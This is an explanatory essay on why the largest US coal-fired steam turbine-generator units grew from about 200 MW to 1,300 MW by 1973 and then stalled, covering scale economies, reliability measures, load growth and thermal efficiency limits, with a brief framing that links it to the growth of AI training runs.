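# Why US Steam Turbine-Generators Stopped Growing, and What This Suggests About AI Training Runs

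## What is a steam turbine-generator unit, and how is its performance measured?

A steam turbine-generator unit is a boiler, a steam turbine and a generator that operate as a single source of electric power. *The Size-Reliability Tradeoff and the Construction Cost of Coal-Burning Generating Units* (Borum, 1989) reports that the largest new coal-burning unit in the United States grew from 175 megawatts (MW) in the early 1950s to 1,300 MW in the early 1970s. The reasons growth stopped there bear on whether the computations that train AI models can keep growing as they have.

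The historian Richard Hirsh (2013), in *Fifteen Years Later*, uses the term "technological stasis" to describe how the technologies that had made electricity steadily cheaper stopped improving. He attributes this as much to the behavior of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers as to hardware problems. Most of the evidence for and against such explanations consists of unit ratings, heat rates and outage rates, which are hard to interpret without a basic understanding of the machine.

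### From fuel to electricity

In a coal-fired unit, the boiler's furnace heats water inside long runs of steel tubing. The largest units can have boilers 150 feet high. A common design of the 1950s and 1960s sent steam to the turbine at 2,400 pounds per square inch (psi) and about 1,000°F.

The turbine is a shaft carrying rings of blades inside heavy steel casings. Each stage has a ring of fixed nozzles followed by a ring of moving blades. In the impulse design, the steam loses pressure and gains speed in the nozzles, and the blades then deflect the jet and absorb its momentum. In the reaction design, typically half of the pressure drop happens across the moving blades, as GE engineers J. K. Reinker and P. B. Mason explain in *Steam Turbines for Large Power Applications* (1996).

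Steam expands to roughly a thousand times its inlet volume by the time it reaches the exhaust, so builders divide the turbine into sections of increasing size. The high-pressure section takes steam straight from the boiler. The steam then usually goes back to the boiler for reheat, returns to the intermediate-pressure section, and passes through a large crossover pipe to the low-pressure section, whose last stage has the longest blades in the machine. Most low-pressure sections are double-flow, meaning steam enters in the middle and leaves at both ends. Bigger units have more parts as well as larger ones. In GE's 1996 range, the smaller units had their high- and intermediate-pressure stages in one casing and a single low-pressure casing. The largest single-reheat machines, above 1,200 MW, had five casings, three of them for low-pressure steam.

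After the last stage, the spent steam enters the condenser, where cold water running through tubes turns it back into water. This keeps the exhaust close to a vacuum, which lets the turbine extract more work. The cooling water also carries away most of the heat that the unit cannot use. Pumps return the condensed water to the boiler.

The turbine shaft turns the generator's rotor, a smooth steel cylinder with windings that carry direct current and make it a spinning magnet. The stator surrounds the rotor and has three sets of fixed windings placed 120 degrees apart. The moving magnetic field induces an alternating voltage in each set (McCalley, *Electric Power Generation and Machine Controls*, 2000), and these windings deliver the unit's output.

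A plant may hold several such units. Gordon (1990), in *Electric Utility Generating Equipment*, points out that each unit can start and stop independently, but regulators, accountants and managers normally count whole plants. A table of plant sizes therefore doesn't show whether a 1,000 MW plant has one very large unit or four ordinary ones. A utility's system includes all of its units and the lines that connect them to customers. The system can keep running when a unit fails if enough other capacity is ready.

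### Why the shaft turns at 3,600 or 1,800 revolutions per minute

Each time a north and a south magnetic pole sweep past a stator winding, the voltage in it goes through one full cycle. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. A rotor with one pair of poles must therefore turn 60 times a second, which is 3,600 revolutions per minute (rpm), and a rotor with two pairs must turn 30 times a second, or 1,800 rpm. In McCalley's general form:

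speed in rpm = 120 × frequency in hertz ÷ number of poles

Because poles come in pairs, a designer can choose 3,600 or 1,800 rpm but no speed in between. The speed also barely varies in operation, because every generator on the grid turns in step with the others. Operators normally hold the grid's frequency within about 0.02 hertz of its target, which keeps a 3,600 rpm shaft within about 1.2 rpm of its intended speed.

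Most large fossil-fueled units of the period ran at 3,600 rpm. Nuclear units commonly ran at 1,800 rpm, as did some of the very largest fossil units, according to *Availability Patterns in Fossil-Fired Steam Power Plants* (Anson, 1977), a study for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body. Some big units, called cross-compound, split the turbine between two parallel shafts, each with its own generator. Units with everything on one shaft are called tandem-compound. As rotors grew, designers could not run them slightly slower to ease the load on them.

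### Fuel efficiency and steam conditions

A unit's size is its rated electrical output in megawatts (MW), a measure of power. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 600 MW unit running at full load for one hour delivers 600,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

The heat rate is the fuel energy that a unit burns for each kilowatt-hour, in British thermal units (Btu), and lower is better. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counts only net output, after subtracting what the plant's own pumps, fans and pollution controls consume. Thermal efficiency expresses the same fact as a percentage. Since one kilowatt-hour is equivalent to 3,412 Btu, EIA's *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?* gives the conversion as

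thermal efficiency = 3,412 ÷ heat rate

so a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh is an efficiency of about 34%. At that rate the 600 MW unit burns 6 billion Btu an hour, or 250 short tons of coal containing 12,000 Btu per pound. Cut the heat rate to 9,000 and the efficiency rises to just under 38%. That looks like a small gain, but it saves 25 tons of coal every hour.

A heat rate measured over a year also depends on how the unit ran. Borum notes that a unit loses roughly the same amount of heat at any load, so it loses a larger share of its heat at low output, and that every restart burns fuel just to reheat the boiler. An unreliable unit can therefore have a worse heat rate than its design would suggest.

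Designers could lower the heat rate by making the steam hotter, raising its pressure, or reducing the heat lost in the condenser. Reheat returns steam to the boiler between turbine sections, and double reheat does this twice. Reheating raises the average temperature at which the cycle takes in heat and keeps the steam drier in the later stages.

Steam units are subcritical or supercritical depending on whether they operate below or above water's critical pressure, which Rose and Joskow (1988), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, put at 3,206 psi. In a subcritical unit, the water boils, staying at one temperature while it turns to steam, and many such units have a drum that separates the steam and recirculates the remaining water. In a supercritical unit, the water does not boil but passes directly into dry steam when it reaches 706°F. The unit therefore needs no drum and uses a once-through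 boiler, in which water enters one end of the tubing and steam leaves the other. Some subcritical units also had once-through boilers, so statistics that sort units by boiler type, as Anson's do, only approximately separate supercritical from subcritical units.

Rose and Joskow date the first 2,400 psi units to 1953 and the first supercritical unit to 1957. The supercritical unit was Philo 6, a double-reheat unit in Ohio. At 125 MW it was small by later standards, but its steam conditions were extreme. It took steam at 4,500 psi and 1,150°F, according to *#228 Philo 6 Steam-Electric Generating Unit*, an entry in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' list of landmarks.

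### Reliability and use

Anson's definitions divide up the 8,760 hours in a year. Service hours are those when the unit is running. In a forced outage, the unit is down because something has failed, such as a boiler tube or a bearing. In a scheduled outage, it is down for inspection and planned repair. A unit may also be able to run but sit idle because cheaper units can meet the demand. Those idle hours count as available hours, because availability measures whether a unit could run, regardless of whether it did.

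Suppose a 600 MW unit spends 900 hours of a year in forced outage, 1,000 in scheduled outage and 500 idle but ready to run. It runs for the remaining 6,360 hours, but for 1,000 of them a broken pump limits it to 80% of full power. Anson converts partial outages like this into equivalent hours of full outage, based on the output lost. A 20% cut lasting five hours counts as one hour, so the 1,000 hours with the broken pump count as 200. If the unit runs at full power the rest of the time, it produces 3.70 million megawatt-hours (MWh) over the year.

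| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | available hours ÷ hours in the year = 6,860 ÷ 8,760 | 78% |
| Equivalent availability | (available hours − equivalent partial outage hours) ÷ hours in the year = 6,660 ÷ 8,760 | 76% |
| Forced outage rate | forced outage hours ÷ (service hours + forced outage hours) = 900 ÷ 7,260 | 12% |
| Equivalent forced outage rate | the same, with the 200 equivalent hours added on top = 1,100 ÷ 7,260 | 15% |
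| Scheduled outage rate | scheduled outage hours ÷ (service hours + scheduled outage hours) = 1,000 ÷ 7,360 | 14% |
| Capacity factor | energy produced ÷ energy at full power all year = 3.70 million ÷ 5.26 million MWh | 70% |

Availability and the two plain outage rates add up to 104% because the outage rates cover fewer hours, which makes each one larger. Each rate leaves out hours when the unit was idle or already down for the other reason, on the argument that a unit already out for one cause cannot be out for another. So subtracting a forced outage rate from 100% does not give availability.

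Capacity factor is the easiest of these figures to find in public records, but also the easiest to misread. Utilities run the units with the cheapest power first. They keep some of these, the baseload units, near full output around the clock, and cycle others up and down with demand. They also hold some running units below full power so that they can raise output within moments. An old unit in good condition may therefore have a low capacity factor because its fuel is expensive. In 1976 the Council on Economic Priorities, a research group, judged plants by adjusted capacity factors, and Anson objected that it had ignored fuel cost and unit efficiency. The Federal Energy Administration had defended the measure for modern plants, arguing that they fell short of full output mostly because of partial breakdowns and seldom because utilities chose to underload them. Anson thought this was largely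 a matter of luck, and untrue of any plant whose output followed demand. His own outage data also had a weakness, because utilities differed in how they reported.

Reserve margin describes a whole power system rather than a single unit. EIA's *Reserve electric generating capacity helps keep the lights on* (2012) defines it as capacity minus expected peak demand, divided by expected peak demand. A system that expects a peak of 10,000 MW and has 11,500 MW of capacity has a margin of 15%. The spare 1,500 MW covers breakdowns and demand above the forecast. In August 2011, a heat wave pushed demand in Texas to 68,294 MW, more than 5% above the figure planners had used, and operators avoided a blackout by drawing on nearly all of their reserve. The larger a unit is, the more of the reserve its failure uses up. In the example system, the failure of a 200 MW unit would use about 13% of the reserve,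 and the failure of a 1,300 MW unit would use about 87%.

### Who bought the units and who built them

Electric utilities, virtually all of them local monopolies, bought and ran the units. Investors owned many of these utilities, and city governments and customer cooperatives owned others. State commissions set the prices that investor-owned utilities could charge, at a level meant to cover costs and a return on the money invested.

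There were far fewer sellers. Gordon cites evidence that General Electric (GE), Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers made almost all the turbine-generators in 1957–59, and that two other firms, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, supplied about 80% of boilers in 1957. Allis-Chalmers stated that it had discontinued its steam turbine-generator business as of December 20, 1962, according to the *Stipulation and Order for Modification of Final Judgment* in a federal antitrust case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. That left GE and Westinghouse as the principal American builders during the years when units grew fastest.

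The manufacturers also did most of the research. Gordon describes utilities as "quality takers", able to choose only among the combinations of price and performance that the makers offered. His later essay, *Forward into the Past* (Gordon 1992), reports Hirsh's objection that this account is one-sided. Two-thirds of utility managers in 1964 were trained engineers. Some of them competed to lead the industry in technology, pressed the makers for advances, and accepted the risk that an unproven machine would disappoint. But by Hirsh's own figures, utilities spent only 0.23% of their gross revenue on research in 1970. Philo 6 fits Hirsh's account fairly well. The utility, American Gas and Electric, did the study that led to the choice of supercritical steam. Babcock & Wilcox then designed and built the boiler, and GE the turbine-generator. Nearly all of this work would appear in the makers' formal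 research budgets, although the utility pushed for it.

In AI, a training run is the single, continuous computation that produces a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

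## How fast did units grow, and why did utilities want larger ones?

State Line 1, a 208 MW unit on the Indiana-Illinois border, held the size record from 1929 until December 1953. Twenty years later the record was 1,300 MW, so almost all of the growth took place within the careers of one generation of engineers.

### The record units

According to ASME's *State Line Generating Unit 1*, from the same list of landmarks as the Philo 6 entry, State Line was 30% larger than the next largest unit of its day. Ohio Power's Muskingum 1 finally exceeded it by 5 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplies power in Tennessee and parts of neighboring states, set several of the later records. According to TVA's *Plants of the Past*, Widows Creek 7 in Alabama was the largest steam unit in the world at 500 MW, and two 704 MW units at Paradise, Kentucky, overtook it in 1963.

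Con Edison, New York City's electric utility, says its 1,000 MW Ravenswood 3 was the world's largest unit when it entered service in 1965. TVA retook the record with Paradise 3, which Power Magazine lists at 1,150 MW and dates to 1970. It then raised the record with two 1,300 MW units at Cumberland, Tennessee, which entered service in March and November 1973, according to TVA's *Cumberland Fossil Plant*. American Electric Power (AEP), as the utility behind Philo 6 was later called, matched them with a 1,300 MW unit at its Amos plant in West Virginia. That plant opened in stages between 1971 and 1973, according to the trade report *AEP Plans $700 Million Scrubber Project at West Virginia Coal-Fired Power Plant*.

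| Unit | Owner | Rating when new (MW) | Entered service | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Line 1 | Commonwealth Edison | 208 | 1929 | – |
| Muskingum 1 | Ohio Power | 213 | December 1953 | 2% |
| Widows Creek 7 | TVA | 500 | before 1963 | 135% |
| Paradise 1 and 2 | TVA | 704 each | 1963 | 41% |
| Ravenswood 3 | Con Edison | 1,000 | 1965 | 42% |
| Paradise 3 | TVA | 1,150 | 1970 | 15% |
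| Cumberland 1 and 2 | TVA | 1,300 each | March and November 1973 | 13% |
| Amos, largest unit | AEP | 1,300 | by 1973 | 0% |

Other units may have held the record briefly between Muskingum 1 and Widows Creek 7, so the 135% increase did not necessarily happen in one step. AEP went on to build more units of the Amos size, with differences in rating too small to count as a new round of growth. *AEP 1300 MW units* (Scherer, Olken and Ettlinger, 1976) describes the electrical design of this then-new series, and AEP (2020) rates two later members, Mountaineer and Rockport 1, at 1,330 and 1,310 MW.

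Ratings for the same machine also vary by source. *KeySpan Conducts 12-Week Major Outage on 1028MW Ravenswood Unit 3* lists Ravenswood 3 at 1,028 MW. TVA lists Paradise 3 at a net summer capacity of 971 MW, 16% below the rating in the table, partly because it is a net figure.

Record-size units were not always single machines. *Design of 1000-MW Steam Turbine-Generator Unit for Ravenswood No 3* (Driscoll, Wilson and Rosenberg, 1964) describes a cross-compound design with one shaft turning at 3,600 rpm and the other at 1,800 rpm, so two generators shared the 1,000 MW.

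Bull Run, a 950 MW TVA unit that started up in June 1967, was smaller than Ravenswood 3, which had been in service since 1965, and only 1.35 times the size of TVA's own units at Paradise (see table). This contradicts TVA's history, which describes Bull Run as nearly 1.5 times as powerful as the largest units then operating. That comparison probably dates from the planning of the unit and was out of date by the time it ran.

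### When did the peak come?

Sources can disagree about when growth ended because some date machines by order and others by start of service. TVA says the Cumberland units were the largest ever ordered when it bought them. Construction began in March 1968, five years before the first unit ran, so TVA probably ordered them around then or earlier. The last big increase therefore came in the late 1960s by order date, but in 1973 by service date. *Managing Electrotechnology Innovation in the USA* (Lee and Loftness, 1987) plots the largest American machines by year of order, while most plant histories use service dates.

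The table covers only fossil units, and nuclear units followed a different timeline. TVA states that the reactors at Browns Ferry, Alabama, were the first that could drive generators of more than 1,000 MW each. TVA ordered the first reactor in 1966, and it entered commercial service on August 1, 1974, according to Power Magazine. A list of nuclear and fossil units by order date therefore shows machines of more than 1,000 MW years before any nuclear unit of that size produced commercial power.

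GE's engineers Reinker and Mason write that GE's largest fossil unit of the 1970s was no bigger than its largest of the 1960s. This seems to conflict with the 1,300 MW units of 1973, but they were describing only GE's own products. The trade report on Amos lists that plant's 1,300 MW machine under Alstom, a European maker, and two 816 MW machines under GE, so at least one of the biggest machines of the 1970s appears to have come from a competitor.

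### The rate of growth

The usual summary is that units grew from about 200 MW to 1,300 MW in 25 years. The average annual rate follows from

growth rate = (final size ÷ initial size)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

which gives (1,300 ÷ 200)^(1/25) − 1, or 7.8% a year. At that pace, size doubles about every nine years.

Growth varied widely around this average. From 1929 to the end of 1953 the record hardly rose. It then grew by about 14% a year from Muskingum 1 to Ravenswood 3 in 1965, but by only 3.3% a year from Ravenswood 3 to Cumberland in 1973. The increase was also smaller in absolute terms, at 300 MW in those last eight years compared with 787 MW in the previous twelve.

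The rest of the industry followed closely behind the few utilities that bought record-size units. In Westinghouse Engineer (1966), J. W. Simpson, who headed Westinghouse's business with electric utilities, compared all the turbine-generators purchased in two periods. In the two years from May 1950, half of the total capacity was in units of 110 MW or larger. In the two years from May 1963, this halfway size was 480 MW. It had grown about 12% a year, rising from about half the size of the largest unit in service to about two-thirds.

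Simpson's measure gives large machines more weight than a simple count would, since one 480 MW unit adds as much capacity as ten 48 MW units. A count of units over a longer period also shows them getting larger. *Forward into the Past* reports that 58% of new units were below 50 MW in 1948, and that 60% were above 500 MW in 1987.

*An Econometric Approach to Technological Change and Returns to Scale* (Roth, 1971) has a third series, taken from *Power* magazine's surveys of plants under construction. The largest unit in the surveys grew from 150 MW in 1949 to 715 MW in 1965, or about 10% a year, which is close to Simpson's rate. The surveys must have missed some units, because TVA was already building the 950 MW Bull Run in 1965.

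### Why a larger unit cost less per kilowatt

The basic reason is geometric. Much of the cost of a boiler or a tank is in its walls, while its capacity depends more on the volume inside. Doubling a sphere's diameter multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight. Engineers approximate this relationship with the six-tenths rule, under which a 1% increase in capacity raises capital cost by about 0.6%. For a sphere, the increase would be about 0.67%, so the rule slightly overstates the savings from size.

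Phung (1987), in *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics*, writes the general relationship as

cost = a + b × capacity^n

where *a* is a fixed cost, *b* is a constant and *n* is the scale exponent. If the fixed cost is small enough to ignore, the cost per kilowatt changes in proportion to capacity^(n − 1). An exponent of 1 means that size makes no difference. The lower the exponent, the more a large unit saves.

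Simpson used a different exponent, three-quarters, which he derived from the power transformer. A transformer has copper windings around an iron core. The cross-section of the iron limits the voltage, and the cross-section of the copper limits the current. Each area grows with the square of the transformer's dimensions, and power is voltage times current, so the rating grows with the fourth power of the dimensions, while the weight grows only with the cube. Weight is therefore proportional to the rating to the 3/4 power, and a transformer of twice the rating needs only 68% more material.

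Simpson considered this "three-quarters power law" typical of electrical equipment, with some exceptions, so it is a reasonable average for a family of products but less reliable for any one of them. Equipment that transfers heat has a slightly higher exponent because its cost depends more on surface area. Steam turbines are more complicated because steam flow and the strength needed to contain the steam's pressure both matter.

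The two rules give quite different savings for the growth from 200 to 1,300 MW, a factor of 6.5. If a 200 MW unit costs $100 per kW, or $20 million, a 1,300 MW unit costs $61 million ($47 per kW) under the six-tenths rule and $81 million ($63 per kW) with an exponent of 0.75. Buying the same 1,300 MW in 200 MW units would cost $130 million.

Real power plants saved less than either rule implies. Phung reports that most engineering studies of coal plants between 400 and 1,000 MW found exponents of 0.7 to 0.9. He also cites separate exponents for capital, fuel and labor from the economist S. Ling, who analyzed several utilities in the late 1950s. The table applies each exponent to the same increase in size.

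| Exponent | What it describes | Cost per unit of capacity at 1,300 MW, relative to 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.487 | Labor at coal plants (Ling) | 38% |
| 0.6 | Six-tenths rule | 47% |
| 0.75 | Simpson's law for electrical equipment | 63% |
| 0.854 | Capital cost of coal plants (Ling) | 76% |
| 0.896 | Fuel cost of coal plants (Ling) | 82% |

Labor has the lowest exponent because a bigger unit still has one control room and one boiler to watch, so it does not need a proportionally bigger crew. Phung cites later work that found little or no difference in staffing between 800 MW and 1,200 MW units.

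By Phung's figures, capital makes up about 40% of the cost of power from a coal plant, fuel 45%, and operation and maintenance 15%. If operation and maintenance costs scale with unit size as labor does, Ling's exponents imply that a 1,300 MW unit would generate power about 27% more cheaply than a 200 MW unit, provided both ran equally often. This is a long extrapolation, since nobody had built anything near 1,300 MW when Ling did his work. Phung doubts that one set of constants can hold from 100 to 1,300 MW.

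### Did the savings show up in prices?

Simpson's law can be checked against his prices. He calculated that, at mid-1960s prices, the mix of turbine-generators utilities bought in the early 1950s would have cost about $26 per kW. The machines they bought in the mid-1960s cost $18 per kW. Both figures come from the same price list, so general inflation cannot explain the difference.

The halfway size had meanwhile risen by a factor of 4.4. The three-quarters law, with its exponent of 0.75, predicts that $26 would fall to $18.00, while the six-tenths rule predicts about $14.40. The three-quarters law fits so closely that the match may not be independent evidence, since a manufacturer may set its price list with such a rule in mind. The mix of machine types also changed between the two periods.

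The turbine-generator also made up only about 10% of a plant's total cost, according to Lee and Loftness. Much of the rest went on the boiler, the building, the cooling system and the labor to put them together. Each has its own exponent, and Phung shows that the exponent for a whole plant is approximately the average of these, weighted by each part's share of the cost. Some costs hardly fall per kilowatt as plants get larger. In one of Phung's illustrations, financing charges rise in proportion to capacity. Increasing their share of the capital cost from 15% to half raises the exponent for the whole plant from 0.554 to 0.760, even though the exponents of the physical components stay the same.

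Two TVA plants give a rough idea of how total cost per kilowatt changed. Colbert, which TVA built with four units between 1951 and 1955, cost $99 million, or $124 per kW, which implies units of about 200 MW. Cumberland's two 1,300 MW units cost $410 million, or about $158 per kW. Consumer prices rose by roughly two-thirds between 1955 and 1973, so Cumberland cost about $95 per kW in 1955 dollars, or 77% of what Colbert did. That is close to the 76% that Ling's exponent for capital implies. But a comparison of two plants proves very little, and this one is biased against the larger plant, because Colbert had the lowest cost per kilowatt of the seven steam plants that TVA built in the 1950s.

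Simpson estimated that larger equipment had cut utilities' total cost of buying and operating equipment by 25 to 35% in 15 years. He was selling that equipment, and his figure covers transformers and switchgear as well as generating units. But the 27% calculated from Ling's exponents falls within his range, which suggests that he was not exaggerating by much.

Larger units also helped to pay for better steam conditions. *Forward into the Past* says that many efficiency improvements required extra capital spending, which a larger unit could partly offset. Phung cites a GE analysis of 305 fossil plants completed between 1960 and 1972, in which supercritical boilers carried a cost penalty for units between 200 and 400 MW. A utility that wanted supercritical steam therefore had a reason to order a bigger unit. This is consistent with Roth's statistical finding that new technology made plants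 significantly more efficient only insofar as it made larger ones possible.

Each doubling in size, however, saved less money per kilowatt than the one before, even when the exponent stayed the same. With an exponent of 0.75, every doubling cuts the cost per kilowatt by 16%. Starting from $100 per kW at 200 MW, the step to 400 MW saves $16 per kW, but a step from 1,300 to 2,600 MW would save only $10. Meanwhile, the risks to a utility of buying an untried machine were at least as great as before.

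### Load growth

A large unit saves money only if customers can use its output. Demand grew fast enough that this was a minor worry. ASME notes that the industry had been doubling its output in less than ten years, which requires growth of more than 7% a year. *Forward into the Past* reports that the output of the whole utility sector, about 70% of which is electricity, grew by 9.7% a year from 1948 to 1953 and by 6.1 to 6.4% a year over the next two decades.

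If a system has a peak demand of 10,000 MW and grows at 7% a year, demand rises by 1,300 MW in less than two years, so a Cumberland-sized unit soon has customers for all its output. A 2,000 MW system growing at the same rate takes more than seven years to add that much demand. If growth falls to 1.1% a year, the rate for the utility sector in 1973–78, even the 10,000 MW system takes eleven years. For most of that time, the utility is paying for capacity it does not need.

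Growth in demand and in unit size also reinforced each other. Cheaper generation helped lower the price of electricity, which fell by about 27% relative to other prices between 1948 and 1968. Utilities advertised to encourage people to use more electricity, and the extra demand justified the next large unit.

Official forecasts gave utilities little reason to hesitate. In his *Letter to the Chairman, Federal Power Commission* (1964, American Presidency Project), President Lyndon Johnson responded to a national survey of power needs and said he expected electricity requirements to double or triple by 1980. Doubling in 16 years requires growth of 4.4% a year, and tripling requires 7.1%. A 10,000 MW system growing at these rates would need between 20,000 and 30,000 MW in 1980, a wide range for a utility ordering machines that took five years or more to arrive.

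The 1965 Northeast blackout added to the pressure. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, writes that it drew attention to how thin utilities' reserves had become after years of low orders. In 1968 GE shipped 12.2 gigawatts of turbines, a company record at the time and equivalent to about 25 units of 480 MW each.

Demand alone does not explain why unit size began to grow rapidly when it did. The industry's output more than quadrupled while State Line held the record for the largest unit. *Forward into the Past* argues that technology was the main constraint in those years. Plants that utilities built in 1947–50 had two units on average, and six of those in its sample had three or four. The paper argues that these utilities would have bought a single larger machine if makers had been offering one at a lower cost per kilowatt.

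The argument is plausible, but it leaves out one reason to buy two units instead of one: both are unlikely to fail at once. Size alone cannot have been the obstacle, because a 208 MW machine had been running since 1929. More likely, makers could not yet build large units that were cheap enough, or ran on hot enough steam, to be worth the risk. Better alloys from wartime work on aircraft and artillery then helped them do so.

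### Interconnection

Utilities also had to be able to cope when a large unit failed, and a connected group could manage units that would be too risky for any member alone. If ten separate utilities each had a peak demand of 2,000 MW and owned a 1,300 MW unit, each would need 1,300 MW of spare capacity to cover the loss of that unit, or 65% of its peak. If strong transmission lines connected all ten, and only one such unit failed at a time, they could share a single reserve of 1,300 MW, or 6.5% of their combined peak.

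The high-voltage lines to do this were fairly new. According to *Westinghouse Engineer*, the first commercial 345-kilovolt line entered service in 1953, and three 500-kilovolt lines followed in 1965. Higher voltages let a line carry more power over long distances with smaller losses. In 1964 only 4% of installed transformer capacity operated at 345 kilovolts, but Westinghouse's engineers expected 30% to operate at that voltage or higher within ten years.

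Simpson thought that pooling of this kind had greatly raised the size at which the penalties for owning large units began to matter. He expected most of this increase to be over by 1970, with only gradual gains afterwards. Utilities can, for the most part, connect isolated systems only once. After that, the pool and the size of unit it can comfortably absorb grow no faster than its members' demand.

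### Why real costs moved in steps

Simpson warned utilities not to plan on the smooth curve that the power laws describe, where each additional megawatt costs a little less than the last. He explained that a manufacturer's costs fall along one curve until a design reaches its limit, then jump to a new curve and start falling again.

His example was the generator. Makers cooled small generators by conventional means. Larger ratings required a wider rotor, and at some diameter the centrifugal force became too great for any affordable material. Designers then had to switch to a more elaborate method such as inner cooling, which removes heat from within the windings and so allows a rotor of moderate diameter to deliver more power. The new system cost more, so the price per kilowatt rose at the rating where it was first needed. As ratings rose further, the price fell more steeply than the theoretical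 curve, because larger units made fuller use of the new design.

A manufacturer might use the same frame for a 10 to 20% range of ratings to avoid designing and tooling every machine from scratch. A utility that ordered a machine just above that range paid for the next larger frame without using its full capacity. Building identical units also saved money, so two smaller ones could recover part of the advantage of one large one.

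Costs were most uncertain for machines larger than any on the market. The cost of the first machine of a new size included research, testing and tooling, and its designers would probably add extra design margin until they had seen it run. Simpson thought this extra cost might be temporary, in which case later machines would return to the old downward trend. He also thought the new size might permanently require better materials or harder manufacturing processes, which would shift the whole cost curve upward. Utilities could not tell in advance which would happen.

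He then listed obstacles that no power law includes. Westinghouse had already spent more than $65 million in eight years on facilities for larger ratings. Railroads limited the size and weight of shipments to sites without barge access, so machines over the limit had to be shipped in sections and assembled on site. Utilities might demand higher reliability from a unit that carried so much of their load, even though it had more parts that could fail. They would also have to hold more reserve capacity and wait for demand to catch up.

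Simpson concluded that it was "not at all certain" that the pattern of the previous 15 years would continue for another 15. He suggested that utilities might sometimes do better with something other than a larger machine.

Simpson's doubts about the trend toward larger units deserve some attention because his own company, Westinghouse, had promoted it. Lee and Loftness describe Westinghouse as generally more aggressive on size than GE, which had an internal policy of going no more than 20% beyond the largest existing unit. Simpson was not entirely disinterested, though, since the same issue of the magazine presented smaller peaking plants, pumped storage and nuclear power, all of which Westinghouse also hoped to sell.

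Engineers had heard such warnings before. *Forward into the Past* quotes a participant in a 1955 technical discussion who believed that unit size had already outpaced progress in metallurgy, but the record unit size then rose sixfold. Simpson was more specific. He identified where the extra costs would come from and acknowledged that they might be temporary. After his article, the fossil-unit record rose twice more, by 15% and then 13%.

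## Why did thermal efficiency stop improving?

Units kept growing until 1973, but the average efficiency of American coal plants had leveled off more than ten years earlier. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) puts average efficiency at under 3% in the first plants of the 1880s and at 32 to 34% from about 1960 to 2006. The cost of coal-fired power, adjusted for inflation, fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. The paper attributes 55% of that fall to improved efficiency, which contributed almost nothing after 1970.

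The best plants stayed several percentage points more efficient than the average. The table's averages come from McNerney and colleagues, except the one for 1947, which comes from *Forward into the Past*. Its figures for the best plants come from Yeh and Rubin's *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves* (2007).

| Period | US average | Best plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1880s | under 3% | – |
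| 1900 | – | 8% |
| 1947 | 22% | – |
| About 1960 | 32–34% | 40% |
| From the 1980s | 33–34% | 37–38% (new plants only) |

The efficiency of comparable plants can fall even when the average stays flat. *Forward into the Past* fits an equation to plant records from 1948 to 1987, holding size, fuel and hours of use constant. After 1968, a given plant burned about 0.9% more fuel per kilowatt-hour each year. Each year's new plants also burned about 0.5% more than those of the year before. Pollution controls account for part of this because they use some of a plant's own power.

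### Why hotter steam yields more work

An engine that runs on heat can turn only part of that heat into work and must reject the rest at a lower temperature. The Carnot limit gives the largest share that any such engine could convert:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero, which means adding 460 to a Fahrenheit temperature. With steam at 1,000°F and a condenser at 100°F, the limit is 1 − 560 ÷ 1,460, or 61.6%. Raising the steam temperature to 1,200°F increases the limit to 66.3%, a gain of 4.6 percentage points.

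No steam plant gains that much, because the Carnot formula assumes that all the heat enters at the top temperature. In a real boiler, most of it enters while the water is warming up or boiling, hundreds of degrees below the final steam temperature. *Steam Turbine—Quo Vadis?* (Gülen, 2021) replaces the top temperature with an average over the heating process. For modern supercritical plants, whose steam reaches 1,000 to 1,100°F, that average is only about 750°F. Even a perfect steam cycle therefore achieves only about 85% of the Carnot efficiency.

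Most improvements of the period, including reheat, worked by raising this average. Water boils at about 545°F under 1,000 psi and at about 660°F under 2,400 psi, so at higher pressure much of the heating happens at a higher temperature. Feedwater heating uses steam from partway through the turbine to warm the water before it enters the boiler, which cuts out the coldest part of the heating.

A rough calculation shows how little the last 200°F is worth. McNerney and colleagues put the ideal efficiency of a cycle at 1,000°F and 2,400 psi, with one reheat, at about 46%. Suppose that going to 1,200°F adds 12 units of heat to every 100 that the boiler already supplies, which is about right for such a cycle. The extra heat enters at an average of 1,100°F, where the Carnot limit is 64%, but the first 100 units still convert at 46%:

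new ideal efficiency = (100 × 46% + 12 × 64%) ÷ 112 = 47.9%

The gain is 1.9 points, less than half of what the Carnot formula promised, and that is before the plant's other losses.

### From the ideal cycle to the power line

McNerney and colleagues list five kinds of loss between the ideal cycle and the electricity a plant sends out. Each leaves a share of the energy, and multiplying these shares gives the share left after all five.

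| Loss | Share that remains | Efficiency so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal cycle at 1,000°F and 2,400 psi | – | 46.0% |
| Heat lost up the stack and through the boiler walls | 87% | 40.0% |
| Imperfect expansion in the turbine | 92% | 36.8% |
| Air drag, friction and electrical resistance | 95% | 35.0% |
| Power for the boiler feed pump | 95% | 33.2% |
| Power for other equipment in the plant | 97% | 32.2% |

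The result is within the range of the US average since 1960. After the same losses, 1,200°F steam adds about 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

By 1960, none of these losses was easy to reduce. The boiler's loss is the largest, but flue gas has to leave the stack fairly hot, or acid condenses out of it and corrodes the ducts. Higher steam pressure also makes the feed pump use more power. Gülen notes that the pump in a 600 MW plant takes more than 20 MW.

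Designers had reached a point where each further step raised efficiency less and cost more. *Forward into the Past* goes further and describes about 48% as a "natural theoretical limit", and Hyman, in *A 10-Point Review of Electrical Technology*, writes that steam turbines reached the limits inherent in their cycle in the early 1960s. Both descriptions are too strong, because the average plant was more than ten points below the ideal figure, and the ideal figure depends on the design. Gülen's is 57% because he assumes hotter steam, feedwater heating and cooling at 59°F.

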